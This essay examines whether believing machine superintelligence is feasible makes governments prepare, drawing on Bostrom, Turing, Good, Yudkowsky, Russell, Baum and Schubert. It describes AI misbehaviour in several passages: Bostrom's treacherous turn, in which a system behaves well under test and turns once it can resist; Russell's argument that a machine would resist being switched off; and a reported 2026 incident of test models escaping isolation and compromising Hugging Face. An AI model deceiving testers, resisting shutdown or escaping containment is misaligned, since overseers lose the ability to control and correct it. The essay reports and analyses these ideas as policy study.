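# Belief in the Feasibility of Machine Superintelligence and Its Effect on Preparedness

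## What superintelligence, belief in its feasibility and preparedness mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some AI developers expect that they or their rivals will soon build one, while others think the idea is remote or confused. Governments have to decide what to prepare for while this disagreement continues. Believing that superintelligence is possible seems likely to make a society prepare for it, but whether it does is an empirical question. The question is hard to study, partly because people use the main terms in different senses.

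### Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as "an intellect that is much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, including original science, sound judgment and dealing with other people. Most writers now follow the broader wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify because its ability is too narrow. A large company or the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom excluded them because they are not single intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. He left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it has experiences, so doubting that machines can be conscious is not by itself a reason to doubt that superintelligence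 is possible.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, means an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive work. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a colleague's book. They criticize the lack of an agreed way to measure AGI. They propose splitting cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and giving the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that beats the sample's median on all ten faculties matches at least half of those people, and one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost any of them.

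*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares systems with a well-educated adult instead, so a machine could plausibly pass the median test and fail this one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and so cannot be the standard of generality. That may be right about the word "general", but it does not address a government's concern, which is how much of the work people now do, including harmful work, a machine could take over.

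Politicians define superintelligence differently again. In September 2026, two progressive members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed to outlaw it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition already includes AGI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives a narrower version, in which the system must exceed humans across most domains. Both versions also include any system able to disempower humanity, however limited its other abilities.

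President Trump used the word much more broadly that same week. Common Dreams reported that he announced government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", on the grounds that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. That usage covers all AI, even spam filters. Mentions of the word in American government papers after September 2026 may therefore reflect the change of vocabulary rather than how seriously officials take Bostrom's idea.

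### Turing, Good and the self-improving machine

In 1951, British radio listeners heard the idea that machines might come to think better than people. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May, the mathematician Alan Turing argued from a property he called universality (Turing, 1951). Given the right program, a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine by working out what that machine would print and printing the same. If a brain is a machine, and calculation can in principle predict what it does, then a computer with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program will behave like a brain.

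Turing himself pointed out three weaknesses in his argument. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy rules out any such prediction. The computer would probably need to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. Nobody knew what program to write, though Turing was inclined to think someone would find it.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing also said that if machines ever out-thought people, it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years, a prospect he called "remote but not astronomically remote". Even if people kept the upper hand by switching off the power at strategic moments, he thought the species would feel greatly humbled. He also suspected that many who rejected the idea did so simply because they did not like it. He was blunter in a second radio talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical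 Theory*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes him as saying there that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Bostrom added two other sources of improvement. Faster chips would speed up a human-level system even if its software stayed the same, and developers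 could copy a skill directly from one system to the next, whereas each person has to learn from the beginning.

Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but his premises show only that a loop could start, not how much each round adds. If every improvement makes the next one harder to find, the loop could slow drastically. A person can accept that machines will one day surpass people and still doubt that the last stretch of progress will be sudden.

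Good continued to believe that a superintelligent machine was feasible, but he changed his mind about what it would do to us. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, a forecast that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* and that turned out wrong. He also held that human survival depended on building it early, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary maker James Barrat later found a biographical note that Good had written in 1998. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good suspected in the note that "survival" should read "extinction", and blamed international competition for making a machine takeover impossible to prevent.

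### Possible, near and dangerous

Polls and speeches often confuse at least three questions about superintelligence. Feasibility belief is a person's judgment of whether anyone can build it at all, regardless of when or with what result. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI capability will arrive. Whether superintelligence would be dangerous is a third, separate question. Much of the worry concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them, but one can also fear a perfectly obedient superintelligence controlled by the wrong government.

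Ruth, an invented survey respondent, is a retired engineer of 71. She thinks people can build a machine far more capable than themselves, since brains are physical things and engineers eventually copy most physical things. She says this will not happen in her lifetime, and that the machine would not be dangerous because whoever builds it will fit an off switch. If a pollster asks only how worried she is about superintelligence, she answers "not at all", and so does her neighbour, who thinks superintelligence is impossible. Their answers are identical, but different evidence might change their minds. A striking demonstration of machine ability might lead the neighbour to reconsider whether superintelligence is possible, but Ruth already accepts that it is. She might change her mind about the danger if she learned that off switches sometimes fail.

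Other wordings also fail to separate distinct views. People who think AI will never surpass humans and people who expect it to in 2050 would both answer no to "Will AI surpass humans by 2040?" "Will superintelligence ever exist?" mixes feasibility with choice, because a person may think superintelligence feasible but expect governments to forbid it. Bostrom treated that question separately. He allowed that political forces might oppose development once machines neared human level, but expected profit, curiosity and military demand to carry it through even without any guarantee of safety. Yes-or-no questions also miss degrees of belief. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half, but still held that people should take the possibility seriously. Neither a yes nor a no would have captured his view.

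Politicians merge the questions too. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Sanders asking whether people really want a superintelligence that could escape human control "when it becomes smarter than human beings". He takes feasibility for granted by saying "when". That is reasonable to say to an audience that already agrees, but it gives Ruth's neighbour no reason to listen.

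Belief also differs from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among a person's or a government's priorities. Ruth could be persuaded on all three questions and still base her vote on hospital waiting lists.

A warning shot, an incident serious enough to reveal a danger but not so serious that it prevents a response, might raise salience quickly. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a likely example. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of this required superintelligence, so the incident bears on whether developers can contain the systems they have now, and only indirectly on whether anyone can build something far more capable.

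### Preparedness, and the chain that is supposed to produce it

Preparedness is the capacity, built in advance, to detect, prevent and respond to harm. It has several parts, and a country can be strong in one and lack another entirely.

Technical expertise means having people who can find flaws in a developer's safety claims. Sanders and Casar propose one way to get it, a board of AI experts attached to a new federal agency. Independent testing means that someone other than the developer examines a system, preferably before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a modest version, a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before public release. Legal powers let the government respond to a bad test result with an order that the company must obey. The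 Sanders–Casar bill would create one such power by requiring federal approval before developers deploy advanced systems.

Emergency plans set out who does what in the first hours. Turing's remark about turning off the power is a decent starting point, but a plan would have to name the official who may order a data centre to shut down, the operator who must carry out the order, and the hospitals that need a warning because their own software runs in the same building. International channels matter because software crosses borders. A simple channel would be a staffed line on which one government can tell another that a runaway system has copied itself onto servers in the second country.

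These parts depend on one another. Officials need testers to know when to use their legal powers, and without those powers a company may ignore what the testers report. It also matters which of the parts exist, because a proposed agency cannot test anything. A president has signed the June order, but according to the Los Angeles Times, the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

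In the usual account, belief leads to preparedness in steps. People come to think that superintelligence is possible, and perhaps near and dangerous. That belief draws attention, which brings money, staff and legislative time, and these become a working capacity.

People may believe superintelligence is feasible but rank it below everything else they care about. Even if they give it attention, they may not fund preparedness, which is much harder to do. The Los Angeles Times observed that Congress had done little to rein in the AI industry, even though some of the industry's most prominent leaders warned of potentially catastrophic risks, and that lawmakers had struggled to agree on rules far less sweeping than a ban.

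Money does not guarantee capacity either. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Many of the good tests are public, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. A well-funded agency could hire good staff and still be unable to measure how close a system has come to human ability. It would be better able to test something narrower, such as whether a model can break into a hospital's network.

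Belief may also direct resources to something other than preparedness. Good, writing in 1965, firmly believed that superintelligence was feasible, and he wanted to build it sooner. Capacity can also grow without belief. A team that hunts intruders in computer networks would be useful against an escaped AI agent whether or not its members think superintelligence is feasible. Preparedness can even increase belief, as when official testers publish an alarming result and the public believes them. If countries whose citizens take superintelligence seriously turned out to be better prepared, that alone would not show whether belief had led to preparedness or the reverse.

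The main views in this debate differ on how belief in superintelligence affects preparedness. Many who warn about superintelligence think that disbelief breeds complacency, so that people who consider the danger impossible, remote or someone else's responsibility prepare less than their own evidence warrants. Critics answer that talk of superintelligence misdirects policy by drawing attention and money away from harms that existing systems already cause. Others think rivalry between developers and between states determines what people notice and fund. Some hold that preparation need not wait for agreement, since expertise, testing and emergency plans would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrives.

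## The view that disbelief leaves societies unprepared

The argument that disbelief leads to complacency depends on three claims: that preparation takes years, that most people will recognize the need for it late, and that nobody can make up for a late start. If any of them were false, a society could safely remain unconvinced until it recognized the need to prepare.

### Lead time

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), taken from a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines that astronomers have found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long it would take. Russell argues that the right time to start depends on how long the work takes as well as on when the danger arrives. Someone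 who thinks superintelligence is forty years away can therefore consistently want the work to begin now.

If preparation takes L years and governments recognize the need for it R years before superintelligence arrives, the shortfall is L − R years, or zero if R is larger. For example, a hypothetical country that needs eight years to pass a law, train testers and settle an emergency procedure with its neighbours, but recognizes the need only three years ahead, would be five years short. When superintelligence arrived, the law might be in force, but the testers would still be in training and the emergency procedure would not be in place.

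Uncertainty about R increases the expected shortfall. Suppose the country needs eight years to prepare, and R is equally likely to be two years or fourteen. The country is six years short if R is two and has no shortfall if R is fourteen, so the expected shortfall is three years. A planner who used only the average R, which is eight years, would see no shortfall.

The formula treats L as fixed, which is too pessimistic. A frightened government can spend heavily and suspend its usual procedures. Money speeds up hiring, though it does much less for research in which each step depends on the result of the last. But the claim that nobody can make up for a late start rests mostly on superintelligence being dangerous. Societies usually learn about a technology from its accidents. Russell notes that in the two decades from 1991 the world added new nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly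 rate just before Chernobyl, and Italy gave up nuclear power altogether. If a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be nobody in a position to learn from the accident. A person who thinks superintelligence is feasible but harmless therefore has no reason to accept this part of the argument.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much warning there will be before AGI. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, has argued that "canaries", milestones well short of AGI, will give ample warning. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this is reassuring only if the milestones come long before AGI, which other experts doubt.

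### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that recognition will come too late. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter*, starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968.

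According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, experimenters asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, they let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it thickened. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. In another version, each student sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, and one student in ten reported the smoke. *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008) quotes the experimenters' description of the other nine, who stayed for the full six minutes, coughing, rubbing their eyes and "doggedly working on their questionnaires".

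If each member of a group of three had behaved like a student sitting alone, the chance that all three would stay silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. At least one person should therefore have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups, but someone did in only 38%. Eight groups and ten students are small numbers, but Yudkowsky had read several replications and variations and thought the effect was too large to be a fluke.

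His explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky about something that may be nothing, so each person acts calm while checking how the others are reacting. Since the others are also acting calm, everyone concludes that there is no emergency.

A fire alarm breaks the deadlock by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can walk out without embarrassment. Yudkowsky thinks smoke coming from under a door is much stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, and he could not remember a single alarm in his life that had turned out to be a real fire. He thinks AI will produce many suggestive signs, all open to dispute, but no equivalent of a fire alarm that would make concern socially safe before a working AGI exists.

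If he is right, disbelief is only part of the problem, since the students in the room may well have suspected a fire. Yudkowsky offers a test for people who say AGI is too uncertain to act on. They imagine that they still give it a 50% chance within some number of years, but that everyone else on Earth agrees and approves of acting on it. If acting feels quite different in that case, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back. His view also implies that persuading people one at a time might achieve little, and that publishing a poll showing how many others are worried might achieve more.

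The analogy has weak points. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that people leave the building when an alarm rings because schools have drilled them to do so since childhood. This suggests that people could create an alarm for AI by choosing a somewhat arbitrary milestone in advance and rehearsing the response. Yudkowsky partly answers this in his essay, arguing that nobody has convincingly proposed such a milestone and that any two people who tried would choose different ones. That is a claim about how badly people coordinate, which a determined government could prove wrong.

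Bystanders are also more likely to act outside the laboratory. Skeptoid, a podcast on popular misconceptions, cites a cross-national study of video footage in which somebody intervened in about 90% of real public conflicts, most often where the most people were present. But a street fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a wall vent might be steam. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that crowds make people passive in general, but not against the narrower claim Yudkowsky's argument depends on, that they do so when the signs are ambiguous.

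### Why the experts might not see it coming

Yudkowsky thinks specialists often do no better than students answering a questionnaire, even when the technology is their own. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

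Yudkowsky argues that people who say a breakthrough is fifty years away are usually expressing the feeling of not knowing how to achieve it. They would feel the same if it were two years away, and only the few people at the leading project stop feeling this way. A typical forecaster relies on his own knowledge, although progress depends on whoever knows the most. Yudkowsky also argues that forecasters underestimate future tools. In 2017 he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

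These examples are selective. As Yudkowsky admits, people have also said "fifty years" about things that really were fifty years off, but nobody retells those stories. The examples show that a confident expert denial is weak evidence that a technology is far off, but they do not show that AGI is close.

Yudkowsky also had some evidence from AI itself. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a new result came close to that score. Yudkowsky argues that people who cannot say what is impossible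 within two years should not be sure what is impossible within ten.

Yudkowsky also cites a 2017 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A random subset answered a nearly identical question about when every occupation could be automated, and their figure was 121 years. Yudkowsky thinks the answers differ because people were asked to estimate something they cannot. That may be too harsh. Commenters on his essay pointed out that the second group had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, and may have given a later final date to stay consistent. Still, a 77-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that the researchers did not have settled views.

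Machines have also passed many of the milestones people once proposed. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars, and notes that none of them led to wide agreement that AGI was imminent. Yudkowsky attributes this to the tasks themselves rather than to stubbornness. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed. Early successes tend to come on tasks that turn out to have a shortcut, so a sceptic who dismisses each one will often be right.

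In 2017, leading researchers said one thing that would convince them was an AI that seemed smart in conversation. ChatGPT met that criterion for many users. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wondered whether this made ChatGPT an AGI already, and another replied that such systems only predict what other people would say. The disagreement is much as Yudkowsky predicted in the essay.

Yudkowsky's last argument, which he calls the law of continued failure, is that an organization that fails massively will not suddenly become competent at the next warning, since one able to learn from that warning would probably not have failed so badly to begin with. His analogy is a country that protects its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords and will not fix its security after a hundred million of them leak. This is far too strong as a law, because institutions sometimes do reform after a disaster,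 but it seems reasonable as a default expectation about authorities who have so far done nothing.

### When good behaviour reassures

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes how observers could become complacent by reasoning well from what they see. Bostrom imagines decades in which automated vehicles and weapons spread and occasionally cause fatal accidents. After each accident, some people demand tighter rules and others better engineering. Those who want better engineering prevail, and the smarter systems do have fewer accidents. Everyone concludes from solid data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is".

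Then a research group begins testing a far more general system in a sealed environment, and the system behaves very well. These results make it hard to keep objecting. Earlier alarmists were also repeatedly wrong, and the statistics support the optimists. Large industries and many scientific careers depend on going ahead. The researchers release the system, and in Bostrom's story it destroys humanity.

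The tests fail because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A weak system whose goals differ from ours does best by cooperating, since people can still shut it down. Once it is strong enough to resist, it no longer has that reason. If safe systems and disguised unsafe ones both pass a test 99% of the time, researchers cannot tell from a pass which kind they have built. The turn can also happen without deliberate deception. A machine told to please its sponsor will do so by being useful until it is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

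This mechanism affects people who are already convinced that superintelligence is feasible. The researchers in the story are trying to build it but do not believe it is dangerous, and more talk about feasibility would only encourage them.

If good behaviour can never count as reassurance, people who tell Bostrom's story will find it hard to say what would. Outsiders may also be right to discount someone whose warnings have been wrong ten times, at least about the kind of harm she kept predicting. And unlike the system in Bostrom's story, some real systems have visibly misbehaved while far from superintelligent, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 break-out, so today's observers have had warnings that the observers in his story never got.

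### Reasons for dismissal, and Russell's answers

Bostrom's observers are imaginary. Russell collected the dismissals that real ones, many of them AI researchers, had offered by 2019.

Few of them dispute feasibility. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet this does not protect chimpanzees from people. A report from AI100, a long-running academic study of AI, said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell found no argument for this in the report, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. His suspicion that researchers were uniting against what they saw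 as an attack on their field is a guess about their motives. The sentence in the report also refers to a "race of superhuman robots", which one could think impossible without ruling out superintelligence.

Russell quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, who suggested it is too early to worry about superintelligence by comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The asteroid example is one answer to Ng. Russell also thinks the comparison is misleading, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He thinks their work is more like planning to move everyone to Mars without asking what they will breathe.

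Most of the entries in the catalogue concern danger. The most common is that people could simply switch the machine off, an argument that also reassured Ruth, the retired engineer in the previous section. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine would have anticipated this, and that it would not need a survival instinct to resist, because almost any goal is harder to reach once the machine is off. He gives much the same answer to Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who held that machines will not want to preserve themselves unless someone builds in that desire. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Russell replies that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, which is what Pinker was objecting to.

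His answer to Ruth succeeds partly by definition, because a machine that outthinks people at everything will outthink them about switches. But a system that is only somewhat better than people at some things might well lose that contest, and engineers could learn a lot from the attempt. The dispute about R is also about whether engineers would have a period with such systems, and how long it would last.

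If Russell's sample is representative, most of the complacency he worries about does not come from doubting that superintelligence is feasible. Many of these people would say in a poll that it is possible and still see nothing to prepare for.

### Doubt that serves an interest

Some people might also spread doubt out of self-interest. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, discussed this in two 2018 papers. The first, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, considers how people might deliberately sow doubt to keep regulators away from the AI industry or to protect research funding. The institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* summarizes both papers. The precedent is the tobacco industry, which fought regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled.

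In 2018, Baum found only hints of a campaign to promote scepticism about superintelligence. Nobody was paying for advertisements against it, and most of the sceptics seemed sincere. But he thought such a campaign could work unusually well, because the experts best placed to judge AI's risks are often the people building the systems, whereas the epidemiologists who assess tobacco's risks do not produce tobacco. Some of the AI experts' employers also own the platforms on which the public reads the news. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

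The second paper, Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), reprinted in *AI and the Singularity*, proposes ways to counter false beliefs about superintelligence. Its main finding, from psychology, is that false beliefs can persist after they are corrected. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals caused a fire and then learn that there were no chemicals. They accept the correction but later still give the chemicals as the cause. Baum would therefore rather stop false beliefs from spreading than correct them afterwards. He suggests teaching prominent commentators about superintelligence, as climate scientists have done with television weather forecasters, and making errors more damaging to those who make them. In an experiment he cites, American state legislators made fewer false statements after receiving letters warning them about fact-checkers.

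He has little hope that the courts will help. The American case against the tobacco companies began in 1999, after several decades of deception, and the final ruling came in 2009. Like the other measures, a remedy that slow would have to begin long before it was needed.

A more basic problem with Baum's programme is that calling something misinformation presupposes that somebody knows the truth, and Baum himself reports that experts disagree even on whether superintelligence is possible. Tobacco companies were denying an established result, whereas a researcher who doubts superintelligence in good faith is taking a side in an open question. A campaign to damage that researcher's reputation could silence someone who turns out to be right. Baum's more modest proposal, to build expert agreement where the evidence allows and then publicize it, avoids this problem. Of his suggestions, it would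 also come closest to supplying the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thinks is missing.

Honest doubt may be enough to leave societies unprepared. *Don't Worry* cites an article, published two years before the Manhattan Project began, that reassured readers about runaway chain reactions in uranium. The article was a fair account of what most scientists then thought, and at that date it can hardly have been a cover story.

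### Whether people really sleepwalk into disasters

Some of the best objections come from people who take the danger seriously. Stefan Schubert, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), argued that forecasters routinely underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert revolution. Others predicted that resources would run out, or that the date change in 2000 would bring down the world's computers. Schubert thought most of these disasters could have happened, but people acted to prevent them.

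He gives two causes for the bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and forecasters confuse predictions (what they would bet on) with warnings (what will happen if nobody acts). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 50% chance if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and that there is an 80% chance they will act. The overall chance is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, but a forecaster who forgets about the response says 50%. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends stating the conditional figures separately, so that nobody confuses warnings with predictions.

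Schubert added that a forecast of doom may frighten people into preventing it, while a mere warning tends not to, because everyone assumes that somebody will act. Optimism can also prove wrong by leading people to do less, so he did not want his argument to reduce anyone's efforts.

Commenters offered the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis as cases where people did sleepwalk into disaster. Schubert replied that he had claimed only that this happens less often than people expect. Neither his list of examples nor theirs settles the question. As one commenter said, settling it would take a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to assemble.

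The exchange led Schubert to list conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may come too fast to react to, be hard to observe beforehand, or rank below more immediate concerns. Conflict or free-riding may hinder the response, or the problem may prove harder than it looked. Schubert named AGI as a possible example of a disaster that is hard to observe beforehand. On Yudkowsky's account, superintelligence could meet every condition on the list, so one can accept that sleepwalk bias exists and still think superintelligence is an exception. But given Schubert's evidence, anyone who predicts inaction should say which of the conditions holds, and why.

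Muehlhauser wrote *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) to invite help with MIRI's research. It sets out the hopeful case, whose basic structure he credited to his colleague Carl Shulman. According to this argument, visible signals will probably precede advanced AI, since performance in fields like speech and vision mostly improves smoothly. Elites, by which he meant the people who make the big decisions, tend to act on visible signals, as they did with asteroids. They also have selfish reasons to act, because an AI catastrophe would kill them too. So they will take safety measures, and the measures will be good enough.

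Muehlhauser was not convinced, partly because he thought there was more than a 10% chance that no visible signals would come. Elites had mishandled many problems, including climate change, despite ample warning, and he expected their response to AI to be insufficient. In *Elites and AI*, a follow-up that June, he answered "probably not" to the question of whether elites would handle AI well. The last step in the hopeful case is probably the weakest, since a government can notice a problem, care about it and act, but still do the wrong thing.

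Muehlhauser collected passages from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb while looking for historical parallels, and one also bears on Yudkowsky's argument. When an adviser put Einstein's and Szilard's warning about uranium to President Roosevelt, Roosevelt demanded action, even though no alarm had sounded and Fermi himself had recently thought a chain reaction very unlikely. An official called a meeting, but when the scientists asked for a little money for experiments, the Army's representative launched into a tirade. One well-placed believer got the government started, but it still moved slowly. The warning was also about an enemy's weapon, and it is easier to get a government to prepare for that than for a machine its own country's companies are building.

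### Evidence that would tell these views apart

Yudkowsky made unusually explicit forecasts. He predicted that experts would still be disputing how close AGI was when it arrived. A run of frightening results might persuade some sober people that it was fifteen or even ten years away, he thought, but prominent researchers would still call the worry a distraction. He expected any public panic to happen for bad reasons, over relatively trivial dangers, and at a time unrelated to how close AGI really was. He would be proved wrong if researchers and governments broadly agreed years in advance that AGI was close, and then acted. His forecasts could not be fully confirmed until it was too late to matter, but each impressive milestone that passes without such agreement supports them somewhat.

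If the smoke-room account is right and people are hiding their worry from one another, they should underestimate how many others share it. A survey could test this by asking respondents how worried they are and how worried they think most people are. If respondents don't underestimate other people's worry, fear of looking foolish is a poor explanation for inaction, and disbelief or indifference is a better one.

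If Schubert is right, governments will do more as the danger becomes easier to see, and past forecasts that they would do nothing will look too pessimistic. If the law of continued failure holds, authorities who ignored the early signs will mishandle the later ones too. Deciding between these views requires several incidents and some record of what governments did after news coverage faded, since almost any government will hold a hearing after a single frightening incident.

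Testing the claim that disbelief causes the neglect requires comparing people who have the same evidence. If the claim is right, officials who think superintelligence is possible should prepare more than colleagues who do not, and a country whose leaders come to think so should start making preparations it lacked before. If believers prepare no more than doubters, persuading the doubters will not help much. Researchers should measure preparation by whether testers are able to do their work and whether a company would have to obey an order to stop, rather than by counting statements of concern. Schubert and Muehlhauser both expected elites to react, but they disagreed about whether the reaction would be any good.

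## The view that talk of superintelligence misdirects policy

If a government wrongly believes superintelligence is close, it may commit money and its best staff to a danger that never arrives, while software already in use goes on harming people. Some critics fear this more than complacency, and think companies that profit from the belief are encouraging it.

### Assumptions behind the forecasts

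Matt O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made an early case for this view in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023). He argued that nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, so officials have to rely on other people's inferences, which they are badly equipped to check. The main inference was that because more data and computing power had produced better AI systems, still more would eventually produce superintelligence. O'Shaughnessy thought this trend might stop. Developers could run out of good text to train on, investors could tire of the rising costs, and many computer scientists believed that reliable systems would need new methods, which research might never find.

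O'Shaughnessy also thought the phrase "artificial intelligence" leads people to assume that a machine that can do one humanlike thing will soon do the rest. At the time, AI systems were startling experts with their creative work, but huge investments in self-driving vehicles had not yet paid off. He wanted leaders to know how much they assume when they repeat a developer's forecast. He did not say superintelligence was impossible, and none of this shows that it is.

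Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, adds that officials may not know what is being forecast. He examines a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. The definition of AGI shifts during the conversation from something that can do whatever a person could do at a computer, only better, to any system that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the second definition could describe a calculator. When the meaning is this loose, a company can present almost any new product as a step towards AGI.

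Salvaggio draws on a paper he co-wrote about the traps of making AGI the goal of AI research. One of them is "generality debt", putting off hard decisions in the hope that AGI will make them later. His example is people who want to use much more energy now because AGI may tell us how to solve the climate crisis. If AGI never comes, the decisions will still have to be made and the problem will be worse.

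### Who gains from the belief, and what it may cost

Baum worried that AI companies might spread doubt about superintelligence, whereas these critics think the companies have an interest in spreading belief in it. Salvaggio notes that investment in these companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI. An essay in Undark adds that a company gives up far less by calling attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm its products do now. Both worries could be justified, since a company can tell investors that AGI is near while telling legislators that it is too early for rules.

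O'Shaughnessy gives two examples from 2023. The White House negotiated voluntary safety commitments with leading developers, but these applied only to future models more powerful than any then available, and largely excused the companies from answering for the reliability of products they were already bringing to market. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to Congress and proposed a licensing scheme also meant for future systems. He brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, and members of both parties praised his candour.

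A belief that superintelligence is imminent could also make drastic measures look reasonable. O'Shaughnessy worried that it would lead the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips more than the benefits justified. He also thought that requiring companies to get a government licence before training an advanced model would shut out small firms and open-source projects. When AI becomes a national security issue, decisions move to bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups and poorer countries are not represented.

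Hype can misdirect people who are trying to help. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that the roboticist Rodney Brooks led for a 2025 report on AI research, describes social scientists who worked out which other jobs might suit displaced truck drivers. They relied on predictions of when self-driving trucks would arrive, which proved wildly optimistic.

The argument from interest has some gaps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets it out premise by premise and questions whether talk of catastrophe caused the boom in investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed people, which attracted money and also made them worry about where the technology was heading. The paper also finds that companies publicly express strong concern about immediate harms, because those damage their brands. But it accepts that a speaker can distract an audience by talking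 only about abstract future systems while playing down current harms, which is close to what O'Shaughnessy says Altman did.

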